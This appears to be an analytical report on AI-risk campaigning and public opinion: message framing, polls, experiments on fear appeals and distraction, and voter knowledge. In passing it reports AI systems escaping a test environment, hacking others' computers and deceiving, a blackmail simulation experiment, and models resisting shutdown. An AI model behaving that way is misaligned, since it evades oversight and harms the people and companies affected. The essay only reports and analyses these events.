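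Campaigners report public opinion less carefully. According to the declaration's website, Americans chose "human control over speed by 8 to 1". In the survey behind that figure, 80% of 1,004 likely voters chose an option that combined humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Someone who wanted fast development with humans firmly in charge had no option except "not sure". Like other polls, the survey shows that lightly regulated AI is unpopular, but the ratio depends heavily on what the pollsters combined in each option.

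In MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. The title leaves out the condition about methods and understanding, so people who see only the cover, or a placard quoting it, don't learn of it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the forecast and aren't exaggerating their own view for effect. The title would be a poorly calibrated summary of expert opinion, because it presents as certain an outcome to which most researchers give a low probability. Readers who know that it is the opinion of two people at the pessimistic end of the field can weigh it accordingly.

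The statement on Anthropic mixes facts with judgements. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next, which supports much of the accusation. The company also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but the statement is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because its chief science officer defended the change in public. The charge of "self-serving" lobbying is harder to check. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly calling for stronger oversight, but a company can want changes to a bill for honest reasons.

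Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, went further than the statement. He contrasted Anthropic's public warnings with what he said its leaders boast to investors "in private", that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage. But the same claim appears in the prospectus, which anyone can read. Tegmark's contrast between the two messages is still good, but it would have been stronger if he had not suggested that the second was secret.

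Readers could also conclude that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. The statement's introduction mentions "Anthropic and its rivals", but the signed text singles out Anthropic. Four months earlier, reviewers for Tegmark's own institute had given Anthropic a C+ for safety, the highest grade among nine companies. Both judgements can be right if the whole industry is unsafe, and voters would have learned more from hearing both.

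The signatures are poor evidence about extinction because the signatories have such different views on AI. They include Nate Soares, Thomas Dietterich, the critic of the 2023 survey, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster. They share a low opinion of Anthropic's claim to be the responsible company. The list does weaken the accusation that the campaigners are working for Anthropic. Super PACs backed by the industry have made that accusation, and it has some basis, since two of the movement's most important donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company.

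### "We might all die", or jobs and children?

Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. He practised explaining the subject to strangers in bars, airports and taxis, and found that technical terms meant nothing to them. When he said, "I think we might all die," they wanted to hear more.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made the moral case for this approach in "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", an October 2023 essay. They had met many people who privately wanted the development of very powerful AI to stop but thought it impossible. In public these people asked for something milder, for fear of seeming extreme. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even when every sentence is true, because hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people has the same effect as a false statement. They also thought it was self-defeating,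 since politicians will never find out how many people want a halt if everyone who wants one keeps quiet because it seems unpopular. Leahy is now ControlAI's US director, and the group's website follows his advice.

Other advocates prefer to start with harms that people can already see. A mother who worries about her son's chatbot doesn't need to accept a theory about superintelligence before she supports safety testing, and once she has asked why companies can't make a chatbot reliably safe for children, she may see why more powerful systems are a problem. There is a practical reason as well. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damaged relationships. (Which message actually changes minds is a question for experiments.)

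Starting with children isn't dishonest in itself. Chatbots do harm some children, and an advertisement doesn't have to mention every danger. Leahy and Alfour's definition is too broad if it covers a campaigner who talks to parents about what parents care about. It fits better where a supporter would be surprised to learn what she has supported. In its advertisements, the Future of Life Institute asks for "common-sense" rules, but it also wants a ban on superintelligence. Someone who joins because of the advertisements can find the proposed ban in the declaration, but only if she looks for it. The campaign would easily pass the test of not surprising its supporters if the sign-up page mentioned the ban in a sentence.

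Direct warnings can also overstate the risk. In the Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* (May 2025), Sherman described extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". He added that the industry was building machines with "near-term potential to end all life on Earth". The first phrase is a vivid and fair description of extinction. The second goes beyond the Center's own 2023 statement, which was about human extinction and gave no date. With the single word "might", Ladish was both candid and calibrated.

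Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability. She says the money behind the opposing camps has polarised the field and hampered action on AI's effects on civil rights.

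### Does the alarm lead to violence?

In spring 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone using the suspect's name had written on Substack, a newsletter site, about MIRI's book. Chris Lehane of OpenAI and others in the industry blamed the attack on the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers".

A person who is convinced that a few companies are about to kill his family may feel entitled to stop them by any means, and some of the movement's language can be read as supporting that view. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might use force to uphold a treaty, as they do with some other agreements. He has also argued against violence by individuals, but a frightened reader may not distinguish it from enforcement by states.

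But a post about a book is weak evidence of what caused the attack, and many people have read the book without hurting anyone. If stating the danger amounts to incitement, the heads of the AI companies are guilty of it too, including Altman, who has warned since 2015 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Some of the most violent "doomer" posts of 2026 also came from the fake account run by a vendor for the industry-funded Build American AI.

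PauseAI had stated its position on violence long before the attack. One of its leaders said in 2024, "I'm sure we would never condone violence," and the group had also decided against sit-ins and encampments. Activists who found this too timid formed a separate group, Stop AI, whose members block the entrances of AI companies and accept arrest. Stop AI was also committed to non-violence. In November 2025, it announced that one of its co-founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and that it feared he might try to get a weapon and harm people who worked for AI companies. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices.

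Both sides can cite the episode. It shows that despair about AI can push a committed activist towards violence, which the movement's leaders cannot dismiss. But his colleagues cut him off from the group's money and warned the police and the companies they had been protesting against.

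## Do warnings change minds, and what do they crowd out?

Warnings about AI usually make people somewhat more worried, but nobody seems to have checked whether the worry lasts. The largest experiments found no consistent sign that warnings of extinction make people care less about the harm AI does now. Those experiments did not test whether such warnings take news space or lawmakers' time away from other problems. Research on health warnings suggests that frightening warnings work best when people also hear about something useful they can do.

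### What a single warning does

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 Americans with no background in computing on their views of AI before and after they read seven or eight pages. Of these, 97 read warnings: excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and Anthropic's report on its blackmail experiment. A quiz after each article checked that they had understood it, including that the blackmail took place in a simulation.

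The other 718 people read neutral explanations of either chatbots or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers wrote a humanlike version and a plain version of each explanation. For example, one passage was about how models "think and make the decisions they do" in the humanlike version, but mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. The table shows how each group's average answers changed on five-point scales.

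| Text | Readers | How good AI is for society | Confidence in safety testing | Agreement that humans could lose control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 | Hou and colleagues |
| Chatbots, humanlike wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 | Hou and colleagues |
| Chatbots, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 | Hou and colleagues |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 | Hou and colleagues |
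| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 | Hou and colleagues |

The warnings lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points, a tenth of the scale's range. That is a substantial change for less than an hour's reading, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But people's views on whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other workers stayed about the same, as did their views on whether users or developers are to blame when AI causes harm.

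Humanlike wording made almost no difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 questions and was inconclusive on the other. A single reading of phrases such as "the model thinks", which critics of AI hype often object to, doesn't seem to change anyone's opinion, though years of reading them might.

Agreement that humans could lose control of AI fell in every group, because the researchers had changed the questions. Beforehand they asked, for example, whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to agree with. Afterwards they asked whether humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Hou and colleagues compared the warned readers only with their own earlier answers, so they could not tell whether the warnings had any effect. But agreement fell 0.15 to 0.61 points less among these readers than in the other groups, which suggests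 that the warnings did make people more afraid of losing control. The comparison is rough, because the researchers excluded 19% of the readers of one neutral text for failing the quiz and only 3% of those who read the warnings.

### An hour with a pessimist

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a warning delivered in person. At their event at Harvard in March 2026, Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

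Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% gave the same answer both times. The average rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but that is too few people to show that experts became less worried.

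The experts had probably heard the arguments before, so they had less reason to change their minds. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience. Before the event, people's estimates were barely related to how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates.

In 2023, AI researchers' median estimate for the same outcome was 5%. The event moved newcomers further from that figure and made them more confident, which may trouble people who want the public to be well calibrated. But the question told the audience to assume that nobody restrains the companies, which justifies a higher figure.

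We can't infer much about the general public from these results. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the average person there already thought the odds were about even. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The study also had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard a sceptic, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the subject or wanting to please the speaker.

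### Warnings that did less

Smaller tests also suggest that a short text can have an effect. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds, and some may say it worried them just to be polite.

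Other results were less encouraging for campaigners. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of how Americans respond to arguments for AI risk. The researchers ran it four times because they found the first results "very confusing".

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned Americans to read different dates for the arrival of AI that could threaten jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far off, and they did not demand new policies. Many people already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a date may add little to what they believe. Short timelines, such as "before 2030", may therefore create less urgency than campaigners hope.

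The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, ran larger randomised tests. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. But the messages were about bias in AI and used comparisons to amplifiers, credit scores and rigged games. None was about catastrophe. The experiments also ended in the month the open letter was published, two months before the statement on extinction.

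### A real incident compared with executives' warnings

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested whether Americans find catastrophic risk plausible. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

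In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, in August, more had come out about the Hugging Face break-in, so the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment, hacked others and used deception. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

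This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users didn't accept about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. In the August script, it also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The summary gives neither dial scores nor the number of participants, so readers cannot judge how large "sizable" is.

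The result is still plausible. Listeners have to trust Altman to be moved by his warning, and most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. The break-in happened regardless of what anyone thinks of him. Describing it also informs listeners better than his warning does, as long as the script doesn't present it as proof that a future system could kill everyone.

Participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis. A campaign that wants only these measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. Engagious did not test a pause or a ban on superintelligence, which are harder to justify without that belief.

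### Do the effects last?

No published experiment on AI warnings seems to have questioned people again weeks later, so all the changes described so far were measured within a single session.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that most of the effect fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured the opinions of 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after they talked with an AI or a human who tried to change their opinion. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of warnings about AI fades at a similar rate, a video that alarms people in March will have little effect on their opinions by an election in November.

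Experiments may overstate the effect of everyday warnings because participants are paid to read to the end, while most people scroll past. But experiments may also understate it, since participants get one warning and anyone who followed the news in 2026 got dozens. Repetition may explain why the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction has kept rising since 2022. A researcher could test this by sending one randomly chosen group a warning every week for two months, sending another group articles on a different subject, and surveying both groups a month after the mailings end.

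### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release, Crawford and Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

The best-known version was a reply to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published it three days later. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to document their training data and answer for what their products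 do. A *Nature* editorial that June made a similar argument and called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering".

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a response to the editorial, asks why anyone should have to choose between short-term and long-term risks, which may be connected. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the critics' claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from real harm. It argues that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, in which case silence about extinction would not have brought the harm more attention.

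Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

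One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Everyone then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years, or how serious they would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

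| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (p = 0.01) | Hoes and Gilardi |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) | Hoes and Gilardi |
| How likely immediate harms are | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) | Hoes and Gilardi |
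| How serious immediate harms would be | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) | Hoes and Gilardi |

The p-values measure how easily chance could produce such a result, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would make three or four look significant, so the p-values in the table are corrected for this.

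The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first experiment, ratings for immediate harms also rose, perhaps because a frightening headline makes every danger from AI seem more real. They should have fallen if the distraction objection were right about individuals. In all groups of the third experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

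The exception is the second experiment, in which readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would be less serious, as they would if the headlines were distracting them. The result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose figures are compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But the contrary result may not be pure chance, because the second experiment also differed from the third in including British people and asking each person about only one harm of each kind. The article's title, that the narratives "do not distract", is therefore a little too definite. The text more carefully reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

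The experiments don't measure effects on institutions, where the objection is more serious. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper's front page fits only a few stories, and a committee of lawmakers with one hearing that month has to choose between superintelligence and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how extinction warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

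Researchers could measure these effects by counting news stories about chatbots that harm children, or about AI in hiring, in the weeks before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. If the number fell while stories about extinction multiplied, that would support the critics. But the number could also rise, because interest in AI as a whole may grow. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 included the Hugging Face break-in and the harm to teenagers in the same complaints, so at least some officials have used attention to one danger to pursue another.

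### Does fear paralyse people?

Another objection is that people who hear they are all going to die will give up or stop listening. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when this happens. It describes two judgements a person makes after hearing a warning.

Someone who hears a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she asks whether anything would work against it and whether she could do it herself. If both answers are yes, she acts to reduce the danger. Otherwise, she can only reduce her fear, so she avoids the subject, denies the danger or decides that the speaker is manipulating her.

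A smoker who is warned about cancer and told of a free course that helps people quit can sign up for it, but someone who hears that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years can't do anything comparable alone. Ron Theusch, the truck driver in Minnesota, said he had no means of controlling where AI goes. Under Witte's model, frightening him further would mostly lead him to avoid the warnings.

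Research on frightening messages in general is more encouraging. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on such messages, with about 27,000 participants in total. On average the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who got one ended up further in the intended direction than about 61% of those who didn't. The messages worked better when they told people about something effective they could do, but they still had some effect without it, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

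Other psychologists doubt the last point. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok analysed only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it. They found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when that ability was high, though they had few such experiments. Both analyses advise telling people what they can do. Most of their evidence is about health, where people can protect themselves by their own actions. A call to a senator has no such direct benefit for the caller, so the results may apply only partly to AI.

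In the most relevant experiment, 1,200 Americans saw messages about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful message raised people's estimate of the risk most. All three increased support for regulation, but the hopeful one increased it most, partly because it made people think regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Both the fearful and hopeful messages made people more inclined to look for information about AI risks and discuss them, whereas critics predict that people will avoid the subject.

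These results fit Witte's model quite well. They also suggest that the best tone depends on the policy. To support regulation, people have to believe it would work, whereas a pause may appeal to anyone frightened enough to want everything to stop. But it is easy to say that one would support a law or look something up, and these results don't show that people did either after the survey.

Warnings can also weaken people's confidence in safety measures. People who read Hou and colleagues' warnings became less confident that testing makes AI safe, and compulsory testing is one of the measures campaigners most often want. They may have been right, since companies' tests have missed serious problems. But a campaign that tells people AI is beyond anyone's control, and then asks them to support safety tests, gives them a reason to doubt that the tests are useful. Some of the liberals in the Engagious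 groups, including a woman who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?", had similar doubts about whether companies would obey new rules and whether officials could enforce them.

A message can deal with this by naming a specific remedy and explaining how it would work. For example, a campaign could write, "AI agents broke into a company's computers, and their makers took days to notice. A law could require outside inspectors to watch these tests. Your representative votes on such laws, and this is the office number." This message includes a threat, a remedy and a step that takes five minutes, without promising that the step will be enough.

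### Jobs and children, or extinction?

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, thinks campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. Any parent can imagine a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide more easily than a takeover by superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that there is no direct evidence that the first or third reason applies to AI.

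The message test is stronger evidence. On 20 and 21 October 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

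Jobs ranked first on average, followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results are less uniform. It ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose between messages, which is useful for a campaign with one advertisement to place, but it can't show how well any message works by itself. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages still has to call one of them the weakest. Three messages per theme is also very few. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the average for mental health, and a clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

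The Seismic Foundation has also reported that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI. The message test doesn't show this, because it measured what would make people act. In the foundation's five-country survey of about 10,000 people in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls, including their own. So about as many people may worry about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs, but be less inclined to act on that worry. Witte's model would predict this for a danger people feel helpless against.

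The paper also argues that years of extinction warnings had failed to interest the public. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Searches are a crude measure, since someone who has read a newspaper article about extinction has no need to look it up. The argument is also dated, because the paper appeared in November 2025, before real break-ins gave campaigners a concrete case of AI out of control and before Coxon's warning spread widely online.

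The Engagious script suggests that campaigners can talk about both familiar harms and catastrophe. It began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then mentioned catastrophe. The firm had expected familiar worries to be enough to make the larger danger believable, but in the first round people needed the real incident as well. Nobody seems to have run a randomised test comparing this script with one that stops at jobs and children and one that is only about extinction. Such a test could count how many people in each group contact their representative.

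Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to laws that also protect against catastrophe. If a teenager's suicide leads a legislature to require safety tests and independent audits before a chatbot goes on sale, the auditors could later check whether a model hacks or resists shutdown. The researchers admit this may not happen. Lawmakers could respond to the same suicide with an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing about AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

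## Do people understand enough to judge AI policy?

Most Americans know enough to say roughly what they want from AI policy. They want binding rules and humans who can switch the systems off, and a majority still does when pollsters reword the question or present the case against rules. Their answers on particular measures, such as a pause or a ban on state AI laws, are much less firm, and the way a pollster frames the choice can reverse the majority. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether voters who know little can still choose well, and AI poses difficulties for both sides of that debate.

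### Why it can pay to know little

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* that most voters have good reason not to study politics. DBx (2017), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, quotes his remark that a single vote is "lost in a sea of other votes". A voter therefore gets the same government whether or not she has done her homework. Her gain from doing it is at most

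expected gain = chance that her vote decides the result × value to her of the better result

Suppose the better AI law is worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. Her expected gain from voting for that law is one cent, while reading the risk section of Anthropic's share prospectus would take her nearly five hours.

A voter who cares about other people has more reason to read. If the better law is worth $100 to each of 300 million others, the same one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome is worth $30,000 to them in total. Extinction would affect everybody, so a calculation that counts only her own benefit leaves out most of what is at stake. But reading helps only if it leads her to a better vote, and five hours may not be enough when experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

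In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people have no ready-made opinion on most issues. They have considerations for and against, and they answer pollsters based on whichever ones come to mind. The wording of a question, or the question before it, affects which ones do, so the same person can sincerely give different answers on different days. These considerations come largely from politicians, experts and journalists, and people who follow politics closely mostly accept those from their own side.

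Early polls on AI look much as Zaller would expect. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities, a research group, put the figure at 48%. Few people can have changed their minds that much so quickly. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought film robots to mind, and Rethink Priorities offered more answers between the extremes. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions".

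### How people who know little can still choose well

In November 1988 Californians voted on five complicated and competing proposals to reform car insurance. Insurers, trial lawyers and consumer activists were sponsoring or fighting them, and few voters had read the texts. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used a survey of voters to show that those who knew little except where the insurance industry stood voted much like those who knew the details of the proposals. Voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

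The survey covered only 339 people in Los Angeles County, and the scoring gave too much credit to those who skipped the knowledge questions. It also shows only that the second group copied the first, and well-informed people can all make the same mistake. Even so, Lupia identified a shortcut that is compatible with Downs's argument, since a voter who won't spend hours studying a law may still hear within seconds who is paying for it. Lupia and his colleague Mathew McCubbins later argued that a reasoned choice doesn't need full information but "requires the ability to predict the consequences of actions" (quoted in Newswise, 1998).

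Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended the public's collective judgment in *The Rational Public* (1992). They examined half a century of American polls and found that collective opinion on most policy questions changed little between surveys. When it did change, it was usually for an understandable reason, such as a war or a recession. Individuals may answer carelessly, but careless answers in opposite directions cancel out, leaving the views of those who have thought about the question.

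A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose 20% of voters are informed and favour a law by 70% to 30%, while the other 80% guess. If the guesses split evenly, support for the law is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54

and the majority is the same as among the informed. But if a slanted question or a one-sided advertising campaign pushes support among the guessers down to 40%, the total is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46

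and the law loses. Random errors do little damage in a large electorate, whereas errors that everyone makes in the same direction can decide the result. A campaign like Build American AI's paid videos about China could produce errors of the second kind.

### Whom can a voter follow on AI?

The insurance shortcut worked even for voters who distrusted the insurers, because the insurers' interest was obvious. A driver who wanted lower premiums only had to find out which proposals the industry supported and vote against them. So the many people who distrust AI companies may still learn something from the companies' positions.

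Opposing whatever AI companies want is a difficult rule to follow because the companies are on several sides. A voter who opposed whatever AI executives wanted would have had to reject a slowdown in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for one. If she had applied the same rule to Leading the Future's advertisements instead, she would have had to support strict regulation. Anthropic funds a group that wants more regulation, and Leading the Future has changed its position on New York's law.

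The parties don't do much to help people judge AI policy either. Four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% trust the Republicans more, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In an Annenberg poll covered by the Miami Herald (2026), 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump.

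Agreement between the parties on AI may be weakening. In September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. Zaller's theory predicts that attentive voters will follow their leaders once the leaders disagree openly. Later that month 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In June the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter regulation, had found gaps of only two to six points between the parties on its main safety questions. The questions differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that the parties have moved apart. Repeating the June questions would show whether they have.

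Endorsements from famous people are a mixed guide. Ralph Nader, who backed the only insurance proposal that passed in 1988, has signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as have Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Nearly every American could find a signatory to distrust, but a voter might reasonably learn more from agreement among people who usually oppose one another than from any single endorsement.

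Comparing the public with AI researchers gives a rough version of Lupia's test. More than half of the AI researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow or suspend development of the most advanced AI. Ordinary Americans, most of whom know far less about the technology, also lean towards slowing it down. The comparison is limited because researchers who know how models work may know nothing about regulation. Still, the public's view on the general direction of policy is close to the researchers' view.

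### Pause, slow down or stay ahead of China?

In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze. Days later, a CBS News and YouGov poll found that people wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, two goals that seem to conflict.

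Part of the conflict comes from the answer options. According to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax (2026), Politico asked people whether work on more powerful AI systems should pause because AI is already advanced enough, or continue because of the great benefits it could bring. Someone who wanted development to continue at half the speed had to pick one of these or say she didn't know. Many people who chose "pause" may have done so only because it was the more cautious option.

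The AI Policy Institute avoided this problem by testing three policies against each other in pairs. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
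| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |

At least 42% of these voters (63% minus 21%) preferred a ban to no rules but did not choose a ban when standards were available. Their answers are consistent, because they rank standards first, a ban second and no rules last. Random answers to the paired choices would be unlikely to form such a clear ranking. A campaigner might quote only the 63% and a lobbyist only the 21%, but both figures describe the same voters.

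China complicates the ranking, because the effect of an American slowdown depends on what China does. A voter might most want both countries to slow down, but prefer that both race rather than that America slow down alone. She could then consistently tell one pollster that AI is moving too fast and another that America must stay ahead. But someone who thinks America can slow down for two years while China does not, and still end up further ahead than before, holds contradictory views. Pollsters can't tell these two people apart unless they ask whether people would support a slowdown if China agreed to one, and whether they would if China refused.

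Some of the apparent contradictions may come from different people giving different answers. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause. According to Irtafax, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters said that America must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. The two shares total less than 100%, so it is possible that no voter gave both answers.

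Beating China is not the main concern for many Americans. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China extremely or very important, compared with eight in ten for human control, the Los Angeles Times reports. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who called themselves more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. They may want the United States to be first more because of the technology's benefits than because they fear a rival.

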